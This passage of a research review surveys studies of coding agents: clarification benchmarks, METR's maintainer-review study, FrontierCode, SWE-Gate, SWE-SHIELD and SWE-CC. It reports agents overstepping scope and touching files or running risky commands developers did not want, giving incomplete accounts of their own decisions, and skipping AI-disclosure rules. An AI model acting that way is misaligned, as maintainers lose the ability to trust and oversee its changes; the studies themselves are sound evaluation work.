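The result was very different where the missing details were hard to guess. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent starts with a request that leaves out details such as how to start the program and what inputs it should accept. It can ask a simulated client any number of questions, and then it builds the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the acceptance tests on 6 of the 100 tasks when it had no client to question, on 49 when it could ask questions,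 and on 75 when it had the complete requirements from the start.

### Whether the questions are any good

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested the quality of agents' questions. GPT-4o wrote three unclear versions of each of 750 short programming problems: one without the goal, one without necessary conditions, and one with a vague word in place of a technical term. Three senior engineers checked the resulting 2,250 tasks. A system prompt told all eleven agents to ask when a request was unclear and not to guess, so the benchmark does not measure whether they would have asked unprompted.

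The simulated user was a script that searched the agent's question for expected keywords and returned the matching fact. If it found none, it replied that it had no specific requirements and that the agent should follow best practice. A conversation could last five turns.

| Agent | Missing conditions recovered | Average turn at which it recovered them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 1.9 |
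| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64% | 2.4 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 40% | 1.6 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 39% | 1.6 |

The average turn is calculated only from the conditions an agent recovered, so Aider looks quick even though it missed most of them. Aider is a harness that ran a GPT-5 model here, so the gap between its results and GPT5-Coder's suggests that the harness can matter as much as the model.

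One task used "organize" in place of "sort" in a request to order a list by its id. GPT5-Coder asked whether "organize" meant sorting and, if so, in which direction. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items, then about how to handle the id, and took three turns to reach the sort order. CodeLlama sorted the list in ascending order without asking. Qwen's extra turns are a nuisance in a chat window, but if each reply takes a day, the difference between 1.5 and 2.4 turns is most of a day.

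Li, Wu and Chang call vague wording the hardest kind of gap. When GPT-4o had to guess, it passed the fewest tests on those tasks, but only by a small margin (6.7%, against 9.8% and 10.4% for the other kinds). Most agents recovered about as much missing information from vague wording as from omissions.

Even the best agents asked many unhelpful questions. To check the script, the researchers had GPT-4o judge 200 questions from GPT5-Coder and Claude Opus 4.1. It agreed with the script on 96.5% of them, but found that 111 did not ask for the missing information. Unlike the script, a maintainer would lose time answering each of those. The scripted user also replies at once, never contradicts itself and always has the fact ready. *ClarEval* can therefore show which agents ask better questions about small, isolated functions, but its recovery rates are probably higher than agents would achieve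 with busy maintainers.

### Whether agents use the answers

Li, Wang and colleagues measured understanding separately from coding. After the agent talked with the client, one copy of it built the software while another answered 512 questions about the requirements. Among requirements that the client had fully explained, the nine models got between 2.8% and 6.4% wrong. In another 6.1% to 7.8% of all cases, the model described the requirement correctly but its code failed the tests for it.

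Misused answers are therefore a fairly small part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine, still failed 33 of the 100 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed 25 even with the complete requirements. The simulated client was more helpful than most real ones, because it had all the information about the job and a second model checked its replies for accuracy before the agent received them. The design does resemble a pull request in that the agent has to get its answers before it starts and then work alone.

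### Finding the answer without asking

An agent may have the answer in its records of earlier work with the same person. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that only models the user. ToM stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and wants. After each session, the second agent summarises the user's habits and preferences and adds them to a long-term profile. In later sessions, the coding agent can ask the second agent what the user probably means.

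The test paired a coding agent with a second agent on 500 real software issues rewritten as vague instructions. Each issue came with 20 past sessions from one of 15 developer profiles, and a simulated user with that profile answered questions. With Claude Sonnet 4, the coding agent solved 18.1% of the issues alone and 59.7% with the second agent's help. (The paper's introduction gives 13.5% and 57.4% for the same comparison.) On vague issues without past sessions, the gain was much smaller, from 51.9% to 63.4%. Letting the coding agent search the past sessions itself helped less than the second agent did, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%.

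Testing with simulated users probably inflates the gain. GPT-5 rewrote the past sessions to fit each user's profile, which would make preferences easier to detect than in a real developer's history. Some simulated users would answer only one question and could refuse an agent that asked more. Part of the coding agent's poor score reflects this rule, which the second agent could learn from the history. Zhou and colleagues also warn that simulated users may know too much and comply too easily.

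Their three-week study with 17 professional developers avoids these problems, but instead measures how often developers accepted the second agent's suggestions during their own work. They accepted 74% of the 174 suggestions as written and another 12% after changes. The study had no comparison group, and accepting a suggestion such as "keep your code edit minimal" does not show that the finished code was better. The profile also describes the person running the agent. An outsider's agent would have no private history with the maintainers, so it could learn their preferences only from public threads.

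The repository often contains the missing requirement. Liu, Liu and colleagues read 100 real sessions between developers and agents for *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026). In 56 of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that developers added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

Sometimes asking doesn't help, because the user does not know the answer either. In an example Liu and colleagues use, payments keep timing out and the user asks for a module that retries them. The user doesn't know that a payment that timed out has usually gone through, with only the reply lost, so a simple retry charges the customer twice. The agent can find this out by reading the request logs.

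The researchers built 64 tasks of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64% of them when it was given every requirement in writing and 11% when it had to discover some for itself. The scores of the seven other leading models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. In a fifth of 100 failed attempts the researchers examined, the agent had run a check that displayed the problem but never fixed it. Requiring three models to write a plan before coding did not help any of them complete more tasks. The researchers deliberately hid something in every task, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work. It does show that agents often overlook requirements that appear only in the project's records, even when they can follow the same requirements in a full specification.

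### When developers want an agent to check in

In their survey of August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in during a task. The most common reasons concerned what the agent was trying to do:

| Reason for stepping in | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
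| It changed more than the developer had asked for | 51% |
| It was about to change files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

These figures are the shares of developers who gave each reason, so they do not show how often each problem occurs. One developer complained of "spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions".

Most of the developers (57%) wanted the agent to pause and check in when instructions are ambiguous, and 65% wanted a check-in before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code. Among those who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood a task, 66% wanted a check-in for ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the rest.

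The respondents chose to take part and answered from memory. Their answers also describe the operator's side, often in sessions the developer was watching, where a question causes almost no delay. The 57% might be lower if every check-in delayed the work by a day. Nobody asked maintainers the same question about pull requests from outside contributors.

### Needless questions and missing replies

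An agent can also ask unnecessary questions. Fang and colleagues compared two harnesses running the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the 80 complete problems, where no question was necessary. OpenHands asked at least one question on 32.5% of them, and Claude Code did on 5%. On the unclear problems, OpenHands asked only slightly more of the required questions, 8% compared with Claude Code's 6%. Simply making an agent more willing to ask can add interruptions without helping it notice what is unclear.

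An agent that asks a question on a pull request may never get a reply. Many of the rejected pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues read had received no meaningful human attention, so a question there would probably have gone unanswered too. The harness can also make it impossible for the agent to wait for an answer. Copilot's sessions have a time limit, so its question stays in the thread until someone's reply starts the agent again. Some agents halted mid-task in NL2Repo-Bench, a test in which they build a whole repository from a written specification.

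An agent can avoid the wait by making its best guess and stating it in the pull request. A useful statement covers what the request left open, what the agent chose and what it could have done instead. In the date-parser case, it might read: "It is unclear from the issue whether existing results may change. This pull request swaps the default order, but adding an optional argument instead would leave existing calls unchanged." The maintainer could have rejected the swap after reading those two sentences.

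The earlier calculation can include this option. Suppose that the maintainer takes 1 minute to read the stated assumption, and that reading it reduces the time lost to a wrong guess from 30 minutes to 10. The maintainer then spends an average of 1 + 10(1 − p) minutes. This is less than either asking or a silent guess would take when the guess is between 80% and 95% likely to be right, and the operator waits no longer than with a silent guess. Above 95%, a silent guess takes less of the maintainer's time. Below 80%, or where a mistake would be hard to undo, the maintainer is still better off with a question.

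Agents rarely write such statements unprompted. Fang and colleagues had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, make 40 small changes to Python projects and briefly explain each one. Its explanations mentioned 70 decisions but covered the gap, the choice and the alternative for only 2 of them (3%). When the researchers added a plug-in that reviews each change for unstated choices, the share rose to 46%.

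In one demonstration, the agent was asked to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to the Requests library. The agent reported that the work was done, but the plug-in listed five decisions to confirm. One was that Brotli needed a newer version of another package than Requests requires, so some users would not get the feature. The report and its checks added about 25 cents to a 47-cent coding run.

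However, an agent can disclose only the assumptions it has noticed. Across the 40 tasks, 116 of the 262 decisions that the plug-in listed were missing from the agent's own account and were found only by a separate review of the code. Claude Opus 5 both did the work and graded the explanations. Fang and colleagues did not measure whether the longer reports save reviewers time, and a maintainer faced with a long list of trivial choices may start to skip it.

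### Writing the intent down first

Some teams try to remove the gaps before the agent starts by writing a structured specification for it to work from. This is called spec-driven development, and tools such as GitHub Spec Kit and AWS Kiro support it. *Mind the Intent Gap* (Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi, 2026) argues that a specification written by one developer is not enough, because the person who prompts the agent is often not the one who knows the answer. The paper defines the "intent gap" as the difference between what a team has agreed and what it has written down.

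In this method, people from several disciplines first describe, analyse and review a change in one shared document, then meet to settle any open questions. Only one person runs the agent that writes the code, and the agent asks that person about any decision the document leaves open. The change isn't finished until the team has added what it decided, and why, to a permanent record. In the date-parser project, such a record would have contained the agreement two maintainers reached on a call, and the agent could have read it before choosing a fix.

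GPT-5.6 Luna passed 26 more tasks in *SWE-Clar* when it had the complete requirements, which suggests how much good documentation could add to good questions. But those requirements already existed, while a real team has to spend time writing them. That may be worthwhile for a new feature and excessive for a two-line fix. An outsider also can't call the maintainers to a meeting. About ten employees of Ni2, where the method began, have used it since early 2026 and have opened 19 changes with it. Most describe it positively, but Tacheny and colleagues have not yet run their planned experiment, in which some groups of students will use the method and others will work as they like on the same software.

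## Misjudging what maintainers would accept

Suppose the date-parser maintainers settle the open question by rewriting the issue. They ask for an optional `day_first` argument on `parse_date` and state that the default must stay as it is. An agent can meet this clear request with working code and still misjudge what the maintainers would accept. They may refuse the change because they do not want it, or do not want it in that form.

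The agent can be wrong about the goal of the change, its scope, its design or its fit with the existing code.

| What the agent misjudges | Example in the date parser |
|---|---|
| Goal | A user has their agent teach `parse_date` to understand "next Tuesday". It works, but the maintainers want the library to read only dates written in numbers. |
| Scope | The agent adds `day_first` and also reformats the rest of the file. Or it fixes `parse_date` but not `parse_datetime`, which misreads the same dates. |
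| Design | The agent copies the whole parser and changes one line in the copy, so the maintainers will have to make every later fix twice. |
| Fit with existing code | The agent writes its own code to split a date at the slashes, although the library has a helper function for this and uses it everywhere else. |

As with other rejections, the agent is at fault only if it could have known that the maintainers would reject the change. For example, they might have closed an earlier issue and explained why they don't support phrases like "next Tuesday".

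Most of the evidence concerns scope, design and fit. Researchers usually build their tests from issues that a project fixed, so somebody already wanted the change. There is little evidence about agents pursuing the wrong goal beyond counts of rejected pull requests, such as the 24 unwanted features among Ehsani and colleagues' 600 rejections.

### Maintainers review changes that passed the tests

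AI developers have often measured their models' coding ability with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. An automated grader runs the project's tests on the agent's change and counts the issue as solved if they pass. In March 2026, the research organisation METR published a study of whether maintainers would merge changes that pass this grader.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The maintainers reviewed 296 agent pull requests covering 95 issues. The agents ran on five models from 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the automated grader. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the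 grader was rejecting good work. METR found that it had done so on one issue out of 27, so the main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the grader.

The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub and did not know who or what had written each one. METR asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. They had no CI results because the code was old, so METR told them the changes had passed a set of tests. They also had to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

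Maintainers do not always agree with one another or with their own earlier decisions. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided every acceptance rate by that 68%, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%.

On this scale, acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistent reviewing. The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. With a sample that small, the true human rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

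The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being mergeable. They rated 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every change above that mark as a success, the agents' results hardly improved, so most of their rejected changes needed more than a small final fix.

The maintainers chose one main reason for each refusal: the change did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Only the refusals over quality clearly fit the failure described here. The others were mostly for bugs that the tests missed, so the 24-point gap overstates how often agents wrote working code that maintainers did not want.

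The balance between these reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found that more of its changes passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 hardly raised the acceptance rate. It failed the tests less often, but maintainers rejected more of its work over quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Claude models of its time.

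METR also found that maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening. Among only the models that led the field when they were released, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR's main caveat is that each agent had only one attempt. A human contributor can shorten verbose code after a reviewer points it out, but these agents never saw the reviewers' comments. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot write acceptable changes, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The tasks were also small, and the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average. The newest of the five models came out in September 2025, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

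### FrontierCode's test of whether a maintainer would merge

FrontierCode is a more current measure from Cognition, the company that makes Devin. Cognition had more than 20 open-source developers write down in advance what they would require of a change, instead of asking maintainers to read every one. Each developer spent over 40 hours per task, working from a repository they maintain. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the grading, which the current version largely keeps.

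The agent receives a short task description and the project's general guidelines for tests and style. Its change then has to meet a list of criteria, which the graders check in several ways:

- They run the project's build and style checks, along with tests of the required behaviour. A language model may adapt these tests first, so that a good solution doesn't fail because it uses a different function name.
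- They run the agent's own tests on the original code, where the tests have to fail because the problem is still there.
- They check the scope of the change, with limits on which files it may touch and how many lines it may add.
- A language model reviews the code against written questions about its quality, such as whether it follows the conventions of the codebase.

Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would treat failing one as a reason to refuse the change. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

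In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` to a C++ project and use it for every warning. For multi-line warnings, it printed only the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error stream. The output was identical, but the maintainer had made this a reason to reject the change. If the project ever redirects its warnings, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go to the new destination, and the rest will still go to the error stream.

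Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has harder tasks from 55% more repositories, with 43% more blockers. It puts special weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent can infer from the instructions and the code. A typical case is a bug that also exists in a second code path that the request does not mention, as in the `parse_datetime` example above.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 |
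|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

The score for Claude Fable 5.2 is the best in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published with the model's release in November. The other scores are Cognition's, each from the reasoning setting where the model did best.

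A score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the changes cleared every blocker, because a passing change can earn no more than full marks. The share that cleared them is probably higher, so the score does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the changes. If passing changes met 80% of the weighted criteria on average, about 61% of changes would have passed.

The scores also lack a human baseline. METR's maintainers refused about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so a competent outside developer would probably not reach 100% on FrontierCode either. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project merged, partly because reviewers found overlooked edge cases in the merged code. The standard may therefore be stricter than the one contributors to these projects normally face. Cognition keeps the tasks private so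 that models cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the criteria are reasonable.

In FrontierCode, as in METR's study, nobody reviews the agent's change and sends it back. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an agent working alone in a container, a sealed-off computing environment. Both evaluations therefore measure how well an agent anticipates what a maintainer wants, but not how well it responds to feedback.

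### What reviewers point out

Review comments on real pull requests give some idea of what agents fail to anticipate. In one pull request to Arize-ai/phoenix, an agent changed the documentation on evaluating tables of data. A reviewer replied that people more commonly use another function, `async_evaluate_dataframe`, and suggested giving it more prominence. That function already existed in a file the agent had not touched.

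*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) analyzed 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests in 2,034 repositories. A program extracted the names of functions, files and other items from the comments and looked up each name in the repository as it stood when the agent began. In 6.5% of the comments, or about 6,000, the reviewer had named something that already existed outside the change.

Farrag expected such comments to be more common in larger repositories, where an agent sees a smaller part of the code. The odds of such a comment rose by a factor of 1.35 for every tenfold increase in the number of code files (95% interval 1.15 to 1.59). For example, a rate of 5% of comments in a repository of 100 files would become 6.6% in one of 1,000. Larger repositories also contain more names that could match a comment by accident, but Farrag estimated the rate of accidental matches at each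 size and found that it does not explain the rise. Most of the increase was between repositories with under about 300 code files and those with about 300 to 3,000. Above that size, the estimates are too imprecise to show a trend.

Human contributors evidently overlook existing code too. Farrag compared pull requests from agents and people within the same 1,845 repositories and found slightly more of these comments on agents' work, but the difference was within the range he had defined beforehand as negligible. However, many agent pull requests come from the accounts of developers who know the repository well and may have steered the agent, so the comparison does not fully separate agents from people.

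The 6.5% figure is probably too low, because a program that looks for names will miss comments like "we already have something for this" and "we don't do it this way here". It will also miss most remarks about a project's history, since a reviewer can explain, without naming any code, why the team abandoned an approach.

According to Farrag's review of their work, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) used a language model to sort inline comments on agent pull requests in AIDev into twelve themes, and checked its labels against those of one human annotator. Functional correctness was the most common theme, followed by refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), documentation and style. None of the themes is specifically about knowledge of the project, so the results cannot show how often agents lack it. For example, a reviewer's request to use an existing helper would probably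 be counted under refactoring. Haider and Zimmermann also had no human pull requests to compare with.

Khelifi and colleagues (2026) studied how people intervene in pull requests. They classed most interventions in agents' pull requests as guidance, which included enforcing the project's conventions and explaining its particular circumstances. But people intervened in a smaller share of agent pull requests than human ones, and the median pull request in both groups had no inline comments.

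Farrag's review also covers a study by Huang and colleagues (2026) of a single Python project, crewAI, where agents often missed chances to reuse existing code. The project's reviewers still responded to agents' contributions with more neutral or positive emotion than to human ones, so friendly comments are not evidence that an agent's change fits the project.

Reviewers don't comment on everything they notice. Cynthia and colleagues found review comments on 1,501 of the 6,819 accepted agent pull requests in their data, or 22%. Reviewers of the rest may have had no objections, corrected the code themselves, or not looked closely. Studies of comments are therefore better evidence of the kinds of things agents miss, such as helpers and conventions, than of how often they miss them.

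### Turning old reviews into tests

Two benchmarks, SWE-Gate and SWE-SHIELD, test agents on requirements that reviewers keep raising but nobody has written into the project's rules. Researchers collected these requirements from past discussions.

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a code review from Pydantic, a Python library that checks data. A contributor had added a new way to leave certain fields out of the output. It worked, but it changed a public format that other programs relied on, so a reviewer proposed a new optional parameter instead, and the contributor adopted it. This is almost the same as the date-parser case. Separate tests can check whether the fields disappear from the output and whether older programs still work.

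To build many such pairs of tests, the researchers had a language model extract explicit requests from review comments on merged pull requests. They discarded requests about naming, formatting and documentation, and any others that a program could not check. An agent then looked for a place in a different repository where the same requirement made sense. It inserted a bug there and wrote a functional test for the bug and a constraint test for the requirement. It also wrote two repairs. Both pass the functional test, but only one passes the constraint test, which shows that the bug can be fixed with or without meeting the requirement. After automatic checks and a manual inspection, 303 tasks in 75 Python repositories remained.

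In one task, a data library silently accepts a type of data that it cannot export. The agent has to make the library raise an error that names the unsupported type. An error that doesn't name the type fixes the bug, but leaves users to work out which column caused the problem.

He and colleagues ran four models on every task twice, once with only the bug report and once with the requirement stated as well.

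| Model | Working fixes that met the requirement, not told | Told | All tasks solved with the requirement met, not told | Told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.6% | 70.5% | 41.3% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54.2% | 64.4% | 38.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.7% | 64.2% | 36.3% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.8% | 46.4% | 3.3% | 4.3% |

When the agents were not told of the requirement, about 346 of their 706 working fixes (49%) failed to meet it. When they were told, 221 of 644 (34%) still failed. The number of working fixes fell because agents sometimes failed to repair the bug when they also had to meet the requirement. GPT-5.4-mini's score on the functional tests dropped from 71.6% to 61.7%. Each model ran only once per task in each condition, so part of that drop may be due to chance.

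Even when agents could see the requirements, they had the most trouble with those that went beyond the reported bug. GPT-5.5 met 63% of the requirements to cover related cases, compared with 82% of those to distinguish a missing value from an empty one. Cleaning up resources such as open files, which also requires an agent to look beyond the line that failed, was among the weakest categories for the three stronger models.

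SWE-Gate, by He and colleagues, takes its requirements from one project and its tasks from another. It excludes tasks where the requirement did not arise naturally from the new setting, but the maintainers of the task's repository never asked for the requirement. An agent that misses an unstated requirement may therefore have had no way to find it.

SWE-SHIELD applies requirements within the projects they came from. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract each design suggestion and its reasons from review threads. The model checked later commits to see whether the contributor had adopted the suggestion. It then grouped suggestions about the same problem into a design constraint, which lists the possible solutions and when each is suitable. The researchers linked 1,787 of these constraints to 495 issues from six projects and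 checked the links by hand. A second language model judges whether an agent's change complies with the constraints.

Yu and colleagues' main example comes from the web framework Django. A query returned duplicate rows, and a developer fixed this by adding a call to `distinct()`, which removes duplicates. The fix passed every test, and the project merged it. Developers later found that it failed on PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django supports, and reverted it. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers of a new pull request compared three solutions and chose `Exists()`. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, the agent used `distinct()`, and its fix passed all the tests.

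This is partly a matter of taste and partly a hidden bug, because the rejected fix fails on a real database. By the time of the final discussion, the project's history also contained the reverted fix, so a developer who searched for earlier attempts had a good chance of learning that `distinct()` did not work. But the reviewers worked out their reasons for preferring `Exists()` while discussing the change that closed the issue, so an agent that started before that discussion could not have read them.

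In SWE-SHIELD, agents passed the tests on 70% to 76% of the issues from SWE-bench Verified and on at most 43% of a harder set. Their changes met all the design constraints on fewer than half of the issues they resolved. Passing the tests was also almost unrelated to meeting the constraints, with an association never above 0.11 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

SWE-Gate's verdicts are more reliable because its tests either pass or fail, but it covers only requirements that a program can check. SWE-SHIELD includes broader design questions, but it relies on a language model's judgement to extract and apply the constraints. Mistakes at either step would weaken the measured association between compliance and test results, so the true figure may be somewhat higher than 0.11.

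### Missing information or poor inference about people

These results could mean that agents lack the facts, because maintainers keep their expectations in their heads or in old threads that the agents never receive. They could also mean that agents can get the facts but are poor at inferring from them what these particular maintainers would want. Maintainers can fix missing information by writing more down, but if agents are poor at inference, better documentation will help only with the expectations that somebody thought to document.

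SWE-Gate offers some support for the first reading. GPT-5.5's results are the easiest to compare because it produced almost the same number of working fixes in both conditions, 229 and 227. It broke the requirement in 104 of these fixes when the requirement was unstated and in 67 when it was stated, so one sentence of information removed about a third of the violations.

SWE-SHIELD's comparison of models also suggests that the main limit is not their ability to infer design constraints. On the harder set of issues, the models differed widely in how many tests they passed, but their design satisfaction differed by at most 12 percentage points, and they all missed many of the same constraints. If inference were the main limit, stronger models should have had a larger lead in design satisfaction. The models could also have missed the same constraints because they share a blind spot, or because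 some of the constraints are wrong.

FrontierCode 2.0 fits the second reading better. Its thoroughness criteria cover only what an agent can infer from the instructions and the code, and even the best models lose many points overall. Scores also vary much more than on version 1.1, where the eight models Cognition compared scored between 44% and 55%. But version 2.0 also has larger changes in larger codebases, and Cognition has not published separate scores for thoroughness, so it is unclear how much of the spread comes from how well the models infer what is required.

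Neither reading explains why agents still violate requirements they have been told about. GPT-5.5 broke a stated requirement in 67 working fixes, although it had all the information it needed about that requirement. In SWE-SHIELD, giving agents the relevant design guidance lowered the violation rate by at most 6.35 points and left it above 30%. Similarly, *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) found that collecting written contribution rules in one file raised compliance by only about nine points on average. Much of what looks like misjudging maintainers may be difficulty in satisfying several conditions at once.

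An experiment could separate these explanations by giving agents the same tasks under three conditions. In the first, agents would get only the issue and the code. In the second, they would also get the project's old review threads, which imply the requirement but never state it as a rule. In the third, they would be told the requirement explicitly. Violations that disappear in the second condition would come from missing information, those that disappear only in the third from poor inference, and those that remain from poor execution.

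SWE-Gate has the first and third conditions but not the second. Zhou and colleagues' test with simulated users comes closest to the second. In that test, coding agents did better when another agent interpreted the past sessions than when they searched those sessions themselves. This suggests that access to the evidence is not enough, at least for models from 2025.

The experiment would also need skilled developers who are new to the project, working from the same old threads. If they missed the same requirements as the agents, the threads would contain too little information for anyone to infer them, and it would make little sense to blame the agents' understanding of people. This is a real possibility, because Farrag found that reviewers point human contributors to existing code almost as often as they point agents to it.

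## Missing or breaking a project's contribution rules

Suppose the date-parser library's contribution guide requires an entry in a file called CHANGES for every change that users will notice. An agent has added the optional `day_first` argument exactly as the maintainers asked. The rule is in the repository, so the agent doesn't have to infer it from old review threads.

To follow a contribution rule, an agent has to find it, recognize that it applies, carry it out and check the result. It can fail at any of these steps. Suppose a project's contribution guide requires a changelog entry for every change that users would notice, and the agent adds an optional argument. The agent may never open the guide, or may read it but decide that the change is too small for users to notice. It may write the entry but put it under an already released version. Or it may put the entry in the right place but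 make a formatting mistake that breaks the documentation, which it would have discovered by building the documentation.

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two real failures in changes that passed all their functional tests. In one, an agent running Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to a filter in Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates. It wrote tests and updated the documentation inside the code, but left out the changelog entry that Jinja's contribution guide requires. An agent can learn to write tests and update documentation from the surrounding code, but nothing in the task hinted at the changelog entry.

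The other failure was in Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens for language models. Its existing code repairs malformed characters before encoding them. DeepSeek V4 Flash added a second way to encode text, in chunks. It kept the repair in the old code, as the task required, but left it out of the new code, which also needed it.

### How SWE-CC turns written rules into checks

The largest test of written rules is SWE-CC, a benchmark that Dang and colleagues built from the 12 Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5 read each project's contributor documentation, pull request templates and instruction files for agents, and split them into 1,759 individual rules. Of these, 989 cover contributor actions that leave evidence a program can inspect. Removing the 166 that were only recommendations left 823 mandatory rules.

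The model then wrote a short program for each rule. The first part of the program, the precondition, selects the items the rule applies to, such as the agent's commits or the files it changed. The second part checks whether each item follows the rule. If the precondition selects nothing, the rule counts neither for nor against the agent.

SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has this rule for commit messages: "Keep the first line 71 characters or less." SWE-CC applies it to every commit the agent made, so a first line of 41 characters passes and one of 93 fails. Django has a nearly identical limit of 72 characters, but the surrounding text allows exceptions, so SWE-CC treats it as a recommendation and does not test it. An agent that searched for the number and read only that sentence would miss that exceptions are allowed.

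Some checks are exact, such as counting characters, but 529 of the 823 are approximate. For example, Django requires commit messages in the past tense, and the check looks for a leading verb that ends in "-ed" or appears on a list of 118 irregular forms. Its results matched a reader's judgment on 99.6% of 3,661 commits. Two software engineers reviewed 150 of the 823 checks and accepted about 87%. Most of the faulty checks applied a rule too broadly, which can count unrelated work as a violation. When Dang and colleagues used only the exact checks, no compliance rate changed by more than 4.7 percentage points.

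The 500 tasks extend the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agent had to fix the issue, update the tests, make a real commit and write a pull request description. Two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, each ran four models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. In one condition, the agent received the web address of the project's guidelines and was told to read them before starting. In the other, it received the extracted rules in a single local file and was also told to read them. There were 8,000 runs in total.

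### Which rules the agents broke

When the agents had only the web address, they fixed about 83% of the issues but broke 43.1% of the applicable rules. About 22 rules applied in a typical run, and the checks determined whether the agent had followed about 18 of them. In runs where the fix passed the tests, the agent broke 7.7 rules on average.

These figures include rules about the use of AI, such as a duty to disclose it. Agents broke these rules about 80% of the time, and based on the results for each category, they account for nearly 40% of all violations. Agents broke about 33% of the remaining rules, which cover style, tests, documentation, commits and process.

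In successful runs, 50.3% of violations occurred before the agent packaged its final commit. For example, an agent might commit without first running the test suite, which a maintainer who reads only the finished change cannot see. However, the 50.3% probably includes many missing AI disclosures, because the benchmark uses the record of the agent's work to check for those. The figure is therefore not the share of agents that skipped their tests.

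The table shows how often agents in OpenHands complied in each condition. It leaves out the rules about AI use.

| Kind of rule | Example | Complied, given the web address | Complied, given the rules in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | Do not raise the bare `Exception` class (Astropy) | 84% | 86% |
| Specialized changes | Keep data files under about 100 kB (Astropy) | 73% | 69% |
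| Tests | Name test files `test_*.py` or `*_test.py` (Astropy) | 71% | 75% |
| Commits | Use the past tense and end with a period (Django) | 63% | 90% |
| Documentation | Give every public function a description (Astropy) | 62% | 63% |
| Code quality checks | Pass the project's formatting tools cleanly (Django) | 42% | 54% |
| Pull request and release details | Add a changelog entry (Astropy) | 40% | 59% |

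The file made the most difference for rules on commits and pull requests, which vary by project and are easy to follow once an agent knows them. It made little difference for style rules, where the models already follow common Python practice. It made almost no difference for documentation rules, so agents mostly fail to follow those for reasons other than lack of access to them.

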